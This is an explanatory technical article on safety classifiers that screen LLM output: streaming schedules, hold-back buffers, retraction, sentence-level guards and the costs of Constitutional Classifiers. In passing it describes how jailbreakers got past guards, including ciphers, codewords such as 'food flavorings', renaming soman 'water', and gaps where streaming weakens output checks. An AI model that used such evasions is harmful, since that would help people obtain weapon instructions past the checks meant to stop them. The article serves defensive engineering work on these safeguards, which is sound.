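# Streaming, Speculative and Rewriting Strategies for Output Safety Classifiers

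## What an output safety classifier does and what blocking an answer costs

An output safety classifier is a program that reads what a language model, called the generator, has written and estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. Companies that run chatbots put a classifier between the generator and the user, and if the estimate is too high, the user gets a refusal instead of the answer. The classifier is usually also a language model, smaller than the generator and retrained for this task. A guard is any classifier, of any size, that judges whether a prompt or an answer is safe.

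In the simplest arrangement, the generator finishes its answer, the guard checks the whole answer, and the system then shows or discards it. The drawbacks of this arrangement depend mostly on how language models produce text.

### How a language model writes an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides the work on an answer into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces one token per step, using each new token as input for the next step, until it emits a special end token. A 600-token answer therefore takes about 600 sequential passes through the model.

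Every pass needs information about all the earlier tokens. To avoid recomputing it each time, the software stores two sets of numbers (keys and values) for each token in the KV cache. The cache can also outlast a single request. When a new prompt matches stored text, the system skips prefill for that text, and *Tutti* (2026) puts the saving at up to about 90% of the cost per token.

According to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), arithmetic speed limits prefill, which accounts for most of the wait for the first token when the prompt is long. Memory bandwidth limits decode, and therefore the speed of a long answer, because each step has to read the entire cache. A guard that only reads avoids this token-by-token decoding. It can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, so it needs one pass for a text that took the generator hundreds. A guard with its own KV cache can also process new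 tokens as they arrive without rereading the beginning.

Decoding is slow enough for people to notice. At 50 tokens per second, a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds. Most chat products therefore stream the answer, showing the beginning while the generator produces the rest. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* recommends streaming long outputs for this reason, but warns that it makes moderation harder because an unfinished answer may be more difficult to evaluate.

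### Refusals and blocks

A user who asks for a nerve-agent recipe may get a trained refusal or a block. A trained refusal is ordinary text, usually a few dozen tokens long, that the generator writes token by token because developers trained it to decline such requests. A block comes from a separate guard, and it can happen even when the generator would have answered or has already answered in full.

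Software can tell a model's own refusal from a classifier's block. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers who use its Claude models, a refusal that Claude writes arrives as a standard text response. When a classifier intervenes, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal" and a category such as cyber harm. The developer then has to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the block, or further attempts in the same conversation will keep failing.

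Trained refusals alone do not protect a model well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its safety training, 86% of them succeeded, compared with 4.4% when classifiers also screened its inputs and outputs. The test set included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 86% figure does not show how often the model would have helped with a plainly worded harmful request.

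### What a guard reads and how it errs

An input classifier reads only the prompt and can stop a request before the generator writes anything, while an output classifier reads only the answer. OpenAI's moderation service returns separate results for the input and the output. When an answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after the full output has been generated.

An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it, because some answers look innocent alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who instructed a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". An output classifier might mistake the resulting answer for a cooking text, but an exchange classifier has a much better chance of spotting the substitution because it also sees the prompt. The drawback is the extra text it must read, since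 prompts are often far longer than answers.

A guard typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (harmful answers that the guard lets through) but increases false positives (safe answers that it flags). OpenAI cautions that even a refusal may trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content it is declining to provide.

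Because harmful answers are rare, most flagged answers are harmless even when the false-positive rate is low. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is harmful (the prevalence), and that the guard catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones (the false-positive rate). In a million answers, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 safe ones. The flag rate, the share of all answers that the guard flags, is then about 0.11%, and more than nine in ten flagged answers are harmless. These inputs are invented, but whenever prevalence is well below the false-positive rate, blocking mostly affects people who asked for nothing wrong.

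### Four costs, on one answer

In one example, a generator with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) responds to a 2,000-token prompt with a 600-token answer, writing 50 tokens per second. The harmful material begins at token 200 of the answer. The guard is an exchange classifier with 8 billion parameters. The system holds the answer until it is complete, the guard takes half a second to read it, and the user gets a refusal.

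**Guard compute** is the extra calculation the guard performs. Cunningham and colleagues use the common approximation that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it processes. By this estimate, the guard needs 2 × 8 billion × 2,600, or about 42 trillion, operations. That adds 11% to the generator's total of about 364 trillion, whether the answer is safe or harmful.

**Added waiting time** is longer than the guard's half second. With streaming and no guard, the user would start reading almost immediately. With the guard, nothing appears for 12.5 seconds, so every user gets the first word of a safe answer about 12 seconds late, even though the last word is only half a second late.

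**Exposure** is the amount of harmful text the user sees before the system intervenes. Here it is zero because the system showed nothing. If the system had streamed the answer and run the check only at the end, exposure would have been 400 tokens, the entire harmful part. A system's rule for releasing text determines how it trades waiting time against exposure.

**Discarded tokens** are those the generator writes but the user never receives, in this case all 600. If the guard had caught the problem at token 250, the generator would have skipped the last 350 tokens, saving 49 trillion operations, more than the guard itself used. This saving applies only to flagged answers. At a flag rate of 0.11%, discarding 600 tokens per flagged answer averages less than one token per answer across all traffic, so the waste becomes serious only when a guard flags many answers. Under the terms in Anthropic's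 *Streaming refusals*, as of May 2026, customers still pay for output tokens up to the point of refusal.

### Constitutional Classifiers, early 2025

The system behind Anthropic's announcement was the starting point for designs that use less compute. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models generated example prompts and answers for each category, and the researchers produced more by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They then trained an input classifier on the prompts and an output classifier on the answers.

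The output classifier did not wait for the end. It was a language model with one added layer, a "value head", which produced a score after every token. The score estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, given the prefix, meaning the part written so far. As soon as a score passed the threshold, the system halted the stream. For an answer of T tokens with the label y (harmful or not), training minimised

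L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, …, T

where p_k is the estimate after k tokens and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which the researchers kept, with weight λ, to regularise the training. The sum means that every prefix of a harmful answer counts as a chance to predict harm.

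A system that has stopped a stream cannot undo that decision, so in use only the highest score so far matters. Training on that maximum from the start risks instability, because only the highest-scoring token then affects learning. The researchers began with the plain score at each token and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training. Streaming reduced accuracy somewhat. A classifier that gave its verdict as a predicted word did better than one with a value head, and the researchers used that design for the input classifier. For the output classifier they used a value head, because it made streaming simpler to implement.

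An early prototype, designed mainly for robustness, used guard models built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected. In a bounty program, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompting strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

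For the second version, the team trained the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, restricted them to chemical weapons, and widened the list of permitted content. They tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. This version raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

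The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic noted that the rise was not statistically significant. At that rate, there would be 3,800 more refusals per million conversations, and they would fall more heavily on chemistry questions. On chemistry-related prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the guards blocked 3.4% in addition to those the model itself refused. On the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the false-positive rate was 26%.

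The 23.7% is an estimate from prices, not a measurement of running hardware. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from production traffic, found an average of 19,323 prompt tokens and 607 answer tokens, and applied the company's public rates. The rates that Anthropic lists for the two models reproduce the result almost exactly:

| Work | Tokens | Price per million tokens | Cost per 1,000 requests |
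|---|---|---|---|
| Generator reads the prompt | 19,323 | $3.00 | $57.97 |
| Generator writes the answer | 607 | $15.00 | $9.11 |
| Input classifier reads the prompt | 19,323 | $0.80 | $15.46 |
| Output classifier reads the answer | 607 | $0.80 | $0.49 |

The input and output classifiers add $15.95 to a cost of $67.08, an increase of 23.8%. About 23 percentage points come from the input classifier, mostly because it reads long prompts a second time, and only 0.7 come from the output classifier. The calculation assumes that the output classifier reads each answer in one pass, which is cheaper than checking it token by token. Even at Haiku's price for output tokens, $4 per million, the output classifier would add less than four points.

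The output classifier let few harmful partial answers through. In a test on 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, the researchers cut each answer at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model judged the remaining text already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17%. Exposure also depends on the surrounding software. In the earlier prototype, a deployment error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after a flag, and as a result one of them submitted what at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

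A public demonstration in February 2025 exposed a different weakness. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The successful strategies included using ciphers to get past the output classifier and replacing the name of the nerve agent soman with "water". Both exploit a guard that cannot see the prompt.

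Cunningham and colleagues later judged that the overhead and the refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Attackers make up a tiny share of traffic, yet every request needed nearly a quarter more compute, and this version protected against chemical weapons only. The breakdown of the overhead also showed where to look for savings, since the input classifier rereads a prompt that the generator has already processed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues started from an overhead of about 25% and concentrated on prompts because these account for the vast majority of tokens. They looked for ways to reuse the generator's calculations, and to use a check that needs little compute to decide when to run a more demanding one. Later systems have far less overhead, down to roughly 1% extra compute in Anthropic's *Next-generation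 Constitutional Classifiers*.

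## The order in which text is generated, checked and shown

The order in which a chat system generates, checks and shows an answer largely determines how long users wait and how much harmful text they may see, even when the guard stays the same. The table compares five schedules on a variant of the earlier example, with a 2,000-token prompt and a 600-token answer that turns harmful after token 200. The generator now writes 80 tokens per second. Prefill takes 150 milliseconds (ms), the prompt check 200 ms, and each check of the answer 100 ms. Microsoft says its own guardrails add roughly 50 to 100 ms at each point where they run. The other times are illustrative.

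| Schedule | First word appears after | Harmful text the user may see | Discarded on a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the prompt, then generate | 0.35 s | 400 tokens, if the prompt check misses | Nothing |
| Generate while the prompt check runs | 0.20 s | 400 tokens, if the prompt check misses | Prefill and 4 tokens |
| Hold the whole answer | 7.75 s | None | 600 tokens |
| Hold back 200 tokens at a time | 2.75 s | None | 208 tokens, after the user has seen 200 |
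| Show at once, retract on a flag | 0.15 s | 208 tokens | 408 tokens |

The last three rows assume that the guard detects the harm in the first piece of text that contains it. In the last two rows, the guard checks 200 tokens at a time, and the generator produces eight more tokens during each check.

### Checking the prompt before generating

The generator starts only if the prompt passes an input classifier, so the user waits for the check and then for prefill. If the classifier blocks the request, the generator does no work, although Microsoft Azure still charges the customer for evaluating the prompt.

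OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this order when starting the main agent would be too expensive or risky. An agent is a model that works in steps and can call tools, such as a search engine or a payment system. This order leaves the answer unchecked, so if a jailbreak gets past the input classifier, the user receives everything the generator writes. A system that uses this order therefore usually needs one of the output checks below as well.

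### Generating while the prompt check runs

The generator can also start at the same time as the prompt check. The system holds the new text until the check finishes, then releases or discards it depending on the result. This is speculative execution, because generation starts on the assumption that the prompt will pass, as nearly all prompts in ordinary traffic do.

A generator that writes 80 tokens per second can produce at most 16 tokens during a 200 ms check. If the check blocks 1% of requests, the system discards an average of at most 0.16 tokens per request, and every user waits up to 200 ms less than if generation began after the check.

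Prefill changes both numbers. Let c be the time for the check, p the time for prefill, r the generator's speed and b the share of requests blocked. Then:

- The first word appears after max(c, p) instead of c + p, a saving of min(c, p).
- A block discards r · max(0, c − p) tokens, so the average per request is b · r · max(0, c − p).

The figure of 16 tokens is an upper limit, calculated as if prefill were instantaneous. If prefill takes 150 ms, a block discards only four tokens, and the first word appears 150 ms sooner. If prefill takes 200 ms or more, the generator has written nothing when the verdict arrives. In each case, the last word of a safe answer arrives the full 200 ms sooner.

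Most of the waste comes from prefill. By the same compute estimate as before, the 70-billion-parameter generator uses 280 trillion operations to read a 2,000-token prompt and about 2 trillion to write 16 tokens. At a 1% block rate, the average waste is 2.8 trillion operations per request, or 0.8% of the work on a normal answer. Over a thousand requests, this would waste about six cents at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices, and users would wait up to 200 seconds less in total. The waste is smaller when the KV cache already holds most of the prompt, for instance a long set of standing instructions.

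Speculative generation becomes less worthwhile as the block rate rises. If attackers flood a service and the check blocks half of all requests, it wastes an average of 141 trillion operations per request, and the operator would do better to check first. The waste also grows if the system cannot stop the generator after a block. It then discards all 600 tokens of a blocked answer, an average of six tokens per request at a 1% block rate.

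NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes a feature of NeMo Guardrails, the company's toolkit for putting checks around a language model. The feature starts generating an answer while the prompt is still being checked. In the paper's example, 2% of requests are unsafe, so this hides the check's delay for 98% of requests, and the system discards the tokens generated for the rest. The feature is experimental and works only when the application requests the complete answer at once. For streaming requests, the system checks the prompt before generating. This limits the feature's value, because a 200 ms delay is about 2.5% of the wait for a complete 600-token answer but is far more noticeable before a stream starts. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway between applications and models, also validates prompts in parallel with the model request and cancels the request if validation fails.

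### Why tool calls have to wait

Sixteen tokens are enough for a short tool call, such as a command to cancel an order followed by the order number. A speculative run can therefore take a real action before the prompt check has finished. The system can delete unseen text without leaving a trace, but it cannot undo a cancelled order, an email or a payment in the same way.

OpenAI's software kit for building agents uses the parallel order by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a parallel check triggers. Developers can prevent both by switching to the blocking order.

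They can also let the generator write speculatively and stop it only at the tool call. The kit's approval mechanism works roughly like this. When the model requests a sensitive action, the run records an interruption and returns a saved state instead of executing the tool. After a person or an automated policy approves or rejects the action, the run resumes from that state. Users don't notice the stop when they receive an ordinary text answer, because it occurs only before an action.

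In this kit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, so a later agent can make a tool call that no input guardrail has checked. OpenAI advises developers to place validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. The kit's tool guardrails do this for functions that developers define, but not for hosted tools or the built-in tools for shell commands and computer control. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI also advises refusing the action if the review times out.

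Tools that only read data are safer to run speculatively. Looking up a record in a company's own database changes nothing, and the system can discard the result. A request to an outside website is less clearly safe, since the address or search terms may already reveal something private.

### Holding the whole answer

Holding the whole answer gives the guard the most text to judge, but the user waits longer as answers get longer. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a small test with 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it (range 0.45 to 7.42 seconds). The streaming setup sent tokens to the user before checking them, so the test does not measure the wait when a system checks each piece first.

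A service can limit delays by holding back answers only for some users. OpenAI does this as an initial, milder measure against people who may be violating its policies. It delays the stream while it runs additional checks, then either starts the stream or stops the request before showing any tokens.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a similar arrangement in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API. The content of a single request or response can trigger the extra check. If an account has recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems flag as potentially risky, OpenAI may temporarily check every request from that account to its GPT-5.6 Sol model. If the content doesn't pass the check, the user sees the message "This content can't be shown."

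Holding only selected answers for a slow check keeps the average delay low. If the service holds 1% of answers for an extra 7.6 seconds each, the average delay across all traffic is 76 ms. Two-stage guards apply the same principle by using a classifier that needs little compute to decide when to run one that needs more.

### Judging the answer instead of the prompt

Waiting for the answer can also reduce needless refusals. A prompt check must predict the generator's response, and generators already refuse many harmful requests or respond with warnings. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) studied the difference between checking prompts and checking answers in models that accept images as well as text.

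One dataset contains 2,694 pairs of images and questions, and five language models voted on whether each answer was harmful. 500 of the questions were benign and 2,194 were harmful. The generator refused 578 of the harmful questions, gave cautionary answers to 269, and gave harmful answers to 1,347. A perfect detector of harmful prompts would have blocked all 2,194, including 847 with safe answers, which make up 63% of all the safe answers in the dataset.

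LoD, a real detector that classifies prompts using the generator's internal activations, came close to this figure. It blocked 63% of safe answers from LLaVA 1.6 and 64% from Qwen 3.5. Li and Zhan then retrained LoD's classifier on their own data, with labels based on the answers, and it wrongly blocked only 11% of safe answers on LLaVA and 13% on Qwen. However, retraining also raised the share of harmful answers that LoD missed on LLaVA from 0.3% to 9.5%. On Qwen, that share stayed at 0.3% or below.

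OutGuard, the guard that Li and Zhan designed for this task, also reads internal activations. At a given layer of the generator, each token i of the answer has a list of numbers h_i. OutGuard combines them into one list,

z = Σ a_i h_i, summed over i = 1, …, N

where N is the number of tokens and the weights a_i add up to 1. Training teaches the classifier to put most of the weight on a few tokens, because a harmful answer usually contains many innocent words and only some harmful phrases. A final layer turns z into a score. Li and Zhan trained one such classifier for each layer, kept those that did well on validation data, and let them decide by majority vote.

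On the main test set, OutGuard wrongly blocked 7.5% of safe answers from LLaVA and missed 5.5% of harmful ones. For Qwen, the figures were 6.3% and 1.2%. A decision took 0.2 seconds on average. The classifier that Li and Zhan define combines the activations of all N answer tokens, so a system that follows the definition would have to hold the answer until generation ends, although they describe the verdict as arriving before the generator has finished its answer.

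Users would gain less than the drop from 63% to 7% suggests, because most of the safe answers to harmful prompts were refusals, and users lose little when a refusal is blocked. OutGuard also did worse on two datasets it had not trained on, where it wrongly blocked 21% and 26% of safe answers. On XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous (such as where to buy a can of coke), it blocked 58% and 63%, while the other guards blocked 71% to 100%.

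Access to the full answer also does not prevent a guard from wrongly blocking safe ones. ProGuard, which examines finished outputs, blocked 65% and 69% of safe answers on the main test set. Results from the retrained LoD suggest that training labels matter more than access, because a guard has to learn that a safe answer to a bad question is acceptable.

### Holding back a short buffer

A hold-back buffer is a compromise between holding the whole response until it has been checked and showing each token as it is generated. The generator fills the buffer with a fixed number of tokens, then continues with the next batch while the guard checks the first. The system shows each batch that passes. If the guard flags one, the system stops the generator and discards everything it has not shown.

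NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need more context, such as those for invented facts, and 128 tokens for lower delay. By default, the guard also rereads the last 50 tokens before the chunk. The table shows the effects of these settings on the 600-token answer, with the 50 tokens counted in addition to the chunk.

| Chunk size | First text appears after | Number of checks | Tokens the guard reads with 50 of context | Tokens it reads if it starts over each time |
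|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 1.85 s | 5 | 800 | 1,880 |
| 200 tokens | 2.75 s | 3 | 700 | 1,200 |
| 256 tokens | 3.45 s | 3 | 700 | 1,368 |

Only the wait for the first chunk matters much to a reader. A chunk of 200 tokens is about 150 words and takes more than half a minute to read, while the next chunk arrives in two and a half seconds at 80 tokens per second.

The interval can be much smaller. In Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models from several companies, the default interval for agents is 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). At four characters per token, the first chunk would be ready about 0.15 seconds after prefill, but a 600-token answer would need 48 calls to the guard.

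With a buffer, the guard checks all text before the user sees it, but harmful text can still get through if the guard doesn't flag it in time. In the example, the harmful part starts after token 200. With 128-token chunks, the second chunk ends at token 256 and contains only the first 56 harmful tokens. If the guard classifies them as harmless, the system releases them, and the next check comes at token 384. With 256-token chunks, the same 56 tokens come at the end of the first chunk. If the guard flags them there, the user sees none of the response.

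A violation that spans two chunks is harder to detect, and part of it may reach the user before the guard flags it. Suppose a chunk ends in the middle of a credit card number. The first eight digits alone do not look like a card number, so the guard clears them. At the next check, the 50 tokens of context include those digits, so the guard detects the full 16-digit number and raises a flag, but the user already has the first half.

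The other problem is that related facts can be far apart in an answer, which might name a chemical at token 30 and give the quantity at token 420. With 200-token chunks and 50 tokens of context, each check covers at most 250 tokens, so none includes both facts. The guard could reprocess the whole answer at every check, which takes the computation shown in the last column of the table, or keep its own KV cache and process only the new tokens. Without such a cache, an exchange classifier would also have to reprocess the 2,000-token prompt each time. SentGuard, described in the next section, buffers by sentence, so it at least avoids cutting a sentence in half.

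### Showing text at once

The system can send every token to the user immediately and run the guard in the background. If the guard flags the output, the system stops the stream and signals the application to remove the text already shown. The user waits only for prefill. How much unsafe text the user sees depends on how often the guard runs and how quickly it finishes.

Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI all document both approaches, and each uses the riskier one only if the developer selects it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a buffered default for OpenAI models on Azure, in which users receive text in chunks after the filter has fully checked them. An optional "Asynchronous Filter" sends tokens immediately. Microsoft warns that users may see harmful passages that the default mode would have blocked, and guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. That is roughly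 250 tokens, or three seconds of text at 80 tokens per second.

During the stream, Azure sends the application markers showing how much of the text the filter has checked. In Microsoft's sample, someone asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The application receives the words as the model generates them, and the filter then flags a passage ending at character 1,056 as protected material. Microsoft's copyright protection for customers may not cover text that is flagged only after it has been sent. The choice of mode affects exposure and delay, but in both modes customers pay for the tokens generated before the filter intervenes. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the asynchronous mode was a preview for approved customers in 2024, and Microsoft has since made it generally available.

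Amazon Bedrock's default synchronous mode buffers one or more chunks and scans them before release. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that in asynchronous mode, chunks may contain inappropriate content until the scan finishes. If the scan finds any, the guard blocks later chunks. AWS gives no maximum comparable to Microsoft's 1,000 characters. Asynchronous mode also cannot mask sensitive information, such as by replacing a phone number with a placeholder.

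By default, OpenAI's separate Guardrails library holds the whole answer until its checks finish. With streaming on, it finishes checking the prompt first, then checks the output as it streams. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that "violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger" and recommends streaming for low-risk applications where speed matters. OpenAI supplies its moderation scores after the full output, so an application can use them to decide whether to retract an answer but needs another guard if it checks text in a short buffer.

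NeMo Guardrails has the opposite default once a developer turns streaming on. In NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the "stream_first" setting is on by default and sends tokens to the user before the guard checks the chunk. With the default chunk size of 200 tokens, a user could therefore see a full chunk of harmful text plus whatever the generator writes during the check. NVIDIA promotes chunk-by-chunk validation as a way to keep unsafe partial answers from users, but acknowledges that in this mode users may already have received objectionable text. A developer who wants to hold back each chunk until it has been checked has to turn the setting off.

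Streaming can weaken or remove the output check altogether in other products:

- Cloudflare evaluates a streamed answer on one of its interfaces and logs the result, but the user receives the full text regardless. On another, it holds the whole answer and no longer streams it.
- Portkey runs output checks after the stream has ended and sends the verdict as one more piece of data, which the application can act on or ignore.
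- TrueFoundry does not apply output checks to streams at all.

A developer who turns on streaming to make an application feel faster may therefore turn off its protection without noticing.

### What a retraction can undo

A retraction can stop the rest of the answer and clear the screen. If the application also deletes the text from the stored conversation, the generator will not build on it in later turns, and the user cannot scroll back to it. All this depends on the application. NVIDIA's software sends an error message into the stream and leaves the caller to decide how to respond, and Microsoft recommends that developers build text removal into their own applications.

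A system cannot take back text that the user has already read or saved. *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, notes that even when text appears only briefly, a user has time to read a leaked phone number, take a screenshot of a defamatory sentence or act on wrong medical advice. In the example, 208 harmful tokens appear over 2.6 seconds. A person might read ten words in that time, but a program recording the stream captures all 208 tokens.

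Retraction can therefore spare a user most of an unwanted insulting or disturbing passage, but it offers almost no protection against someone trying to extract weapon instructions, because that person can save every token as it arrives and ignore the error message. The guard has to clear such content before it is released.

Retraction also makes false positives more noticeable. When the guard flags a harmless answer, the user sees it disappear while reading it, whereas under a full hold the user would see only a refusal after a wait.

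## Checking an answer sentence by sentence

A buffer with a fixed number of tokens often ends in the middle of a sentence, so the guard has to judge a fragment. SentGuard, released in June 2026, ends each piece of text at a punctuation mark instead. FriendliAI, a model-hosting company, credits it to Jiaqi Yu, Xin Wang and colleagues. SentGuard is a language model with about 4 billion parameters that reads the user's question and the answer so far, then writes a verdict of "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe".

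### Why sentences and not tokens

A guard that gives a verdict after every token can react sooner, but most of its verdicts concern unfinished sentences. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes such a guard and gives the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". The next words could belong to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Stopping the answer there will interrupt legitimate chemistry lessons, but waiting for certainty may let part of the procedure through. By the end of the sentence, the guard often has enough text to tell these cases apart.

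Checking by sentence also takes fewer checks than checking by word. In an example from Mellea's *Tutorial*, a guide to a software library that validates model output, a two-sentence answer triggers two checks when split by sentence and 38 when split by word. The tutorial recommends checking word by word for simple rules, such as lists of forbidden terms, and sentence by sentence for rules about content.

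Every check is another chance to stop a safe answer by mistake. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of the prefixes it checks. If its errors were independent, it would stop 1.6% of safe answers after 16 checks and 15% after 160. The real difference is smaller, because neighbouring prefixes share almost all their text and tend to get the same result. Still, token-level guards such as Qwen3Guard-Stream, covered in the next section, require two high scores in a row before acting.

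A sentence-level guard can read each sentence alone or together with everything before it. Guardrails AI, an open-source validation tool, waits for a sentence's worth of text by default and can check only that sentence, which saves money when the check is expensive. SentGuard reads the whole prefix every time. This costs more, but it lets the guard use the earlier text to work out what "it" refers to in a sentence like "Heat it gently for two hours."

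SentGuard's "sentences" are shorter than ordinary sentences because its splitter cuts at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, including the Chinese versions of all four. The average answer in the developers' timing test had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, so a chunk is about 10 tokens, or seven or eight English words. The detection "within two sentences" that the developers report therefore means detection within about 20 tokens.

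### One chunk behind the generator

SentGuard uses a hold-back buffer like those described earlier, but it holds one chunk instead of a fixed number of tokens. The guard checks each chunk while the generator writes the next, so the user sees text about one chunk behind the generator.

At 80 tokens per second, a 10-token chunk takes 125 ms to write, and SentGuard takes an average of 36 ms to check it. With the 150 ms of prefill from the earlier example, the user sees the first words after about 0.3 seconds, compared with 2.75 seconds for a 200-token buffer. If SentGuard flags a chunk, the system discards about 13 tokens, 10 from the chunk and three written during the check. If SentGuard misses the first harmful chunk but catches the second, the user has seen about 10 harmful tokens.

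Operators can handle an "uncertain" verdict in two ways. The strict policy treats it as unsafe and stops the output. The loose policy lets the text through and stops only on "unsafe". According to FriendliAI, the loose policy has fewer false positives but catches unsafe text later and misses more of it. The developers used the strict policy for their streaming results, so the detection rates below include answers that the guard rated only "uncertain".

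### Training on unfinished answers

A guard trained only on complete answers may judge partial ones badly. SentGuard's developers built the StreamSafe dataset to address this. They used language models to produce paired safe and unsafe answers to simulated harmful questions, and added conversations from Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset. Annotations mark the earliest sentence with evidence of harm in each unsafe answer. StreamSafe contains about 62,000 examples, of which 8,900 are full conversations and 52,600 stop partway through the answer.

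The position of the harmful sentence determines where the developers cut. Take an unsafe answer with 12 chunks in which the harm first appears in the fifth. It yields six training examples:

- The first four chunks, and a shorter beginning of random length, both with the label "safe".
- The first five, six and seven chunks, with the label "unsafe".
- The complete answer, also with the label "unsafe".

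The first pair trains the guard not to flag an answer before harm appears, and the next three train it to flag the answer soon afterwards. A safe answer yields two examples, its opening and its full text, both labeled "safe". An unsafe answer that is harmful from its first chunk has no safe opening to extract.

Training has two stages. The model first learns the task and the output format from full conversations only, then trains on a mixture of full and partial conversations. Training took two hours in total on one NVIDIA A800 graphics processor. To measure the effect of the partial conversations, the developers compared the result with a version trained only on full ones. WildGuardTest is a public test set with many adversarial prompts.

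| Test set | Training data | Caught within 1 chunk | Within 2 | Within 4 | Average chunk of first flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | Full only | 53.87% | 61.27% | 70.77% | 8.87 |
| WildGuardTest | Full and partial | 83.45% | 88.73% | 92.61% | 2.58 |
| StreamSafe | Full only | 49.90% | 66.92% | 91.30% | 2.15 |
| StreamSafe | Full and partial | 54.55% | 89.75% | 96.32% | 1.68 |

The developers argue that the guard has not simply become quicker to flag everything, because the gains persist at later chunks. This argument is weak, since a guard with a lower threshold would also catch more at every chunk. False-positive rates for both versions would show whether the developers are right, but the comparison does not include them.

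But other work makes the developers' explanation plausible. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) found that guards trained on whole answers were clearly less accurate on partial ones. A guard trained for partial answers, called SCM, did about as well as full-answer detection with models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and better with 7 billion.

A guard's size seems to matter much less than its training data. The SentGuard paper repeated the training on four base models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On StreamSafe, all four caught between 89.56% and 89.75% of unsafe answers within two chunks. An operator could probably catch almost as many with the smallest model, at least on similar data.

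### What early detection measures

Across five test sets, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within two chunks. On WildGuardTest the best competing guard caught 71.48%, compared with SentGuard's 88.73%. StreamSafe answers include the model's reasoning as well as its final text, and there SentGuard caught only about half after one chunk but 99.81% after six. It also did well on complete answers, with the highest average F1 score of the guards tested, 88.7%. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful answers caught.)

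The developers also measured how much of each unsafe answer the guard read before stopping the generator. The last column below is calculated from their averages, so it is approximate.

| Test set | Share of answer read | Tokens saved per unsafe answer | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.69% | 64 | 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.73% | 90 | 21 |
| StreamSafe | 9.00% | 164 | 16 |
| XSTest | 7.15% | 253 | 20 |
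| WildGuardTest | 4.67% | 451 | 22 |

The guard stops after roughly 20 tokens on every test set, so the shares vary almost sixfold mostly because the answers differ in length. Unsafe answers average about 470 tokens in WildGuardTest and about 90 in BeaverTails, so 20 tokens is a small part of a typical WildGuardTest answer but about a quarter of a BeaverTails one.

Twenty tokens is very little text from which to judge an answer harmful. The developers count chunks from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm begins, so a guard that flags too early still gets full credit if the answer later turns harmful. Such a guard could score well by relying almost entirely on the question.

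Lenin and colleagues found this fault in an early version of their own token-level guard. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe answers in its first training set contained any safe text before the harm, so the guard could learn to classify answers from the prompt. They then tested it on 332 pairs of answers. Each pair responded to the same prompt, but one answer turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard got 13.9% of the pairs right, flagging the harmful answer and passing the safe one. It flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, a mistake one would expect occasionally if its flags depended on the content of the answers. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

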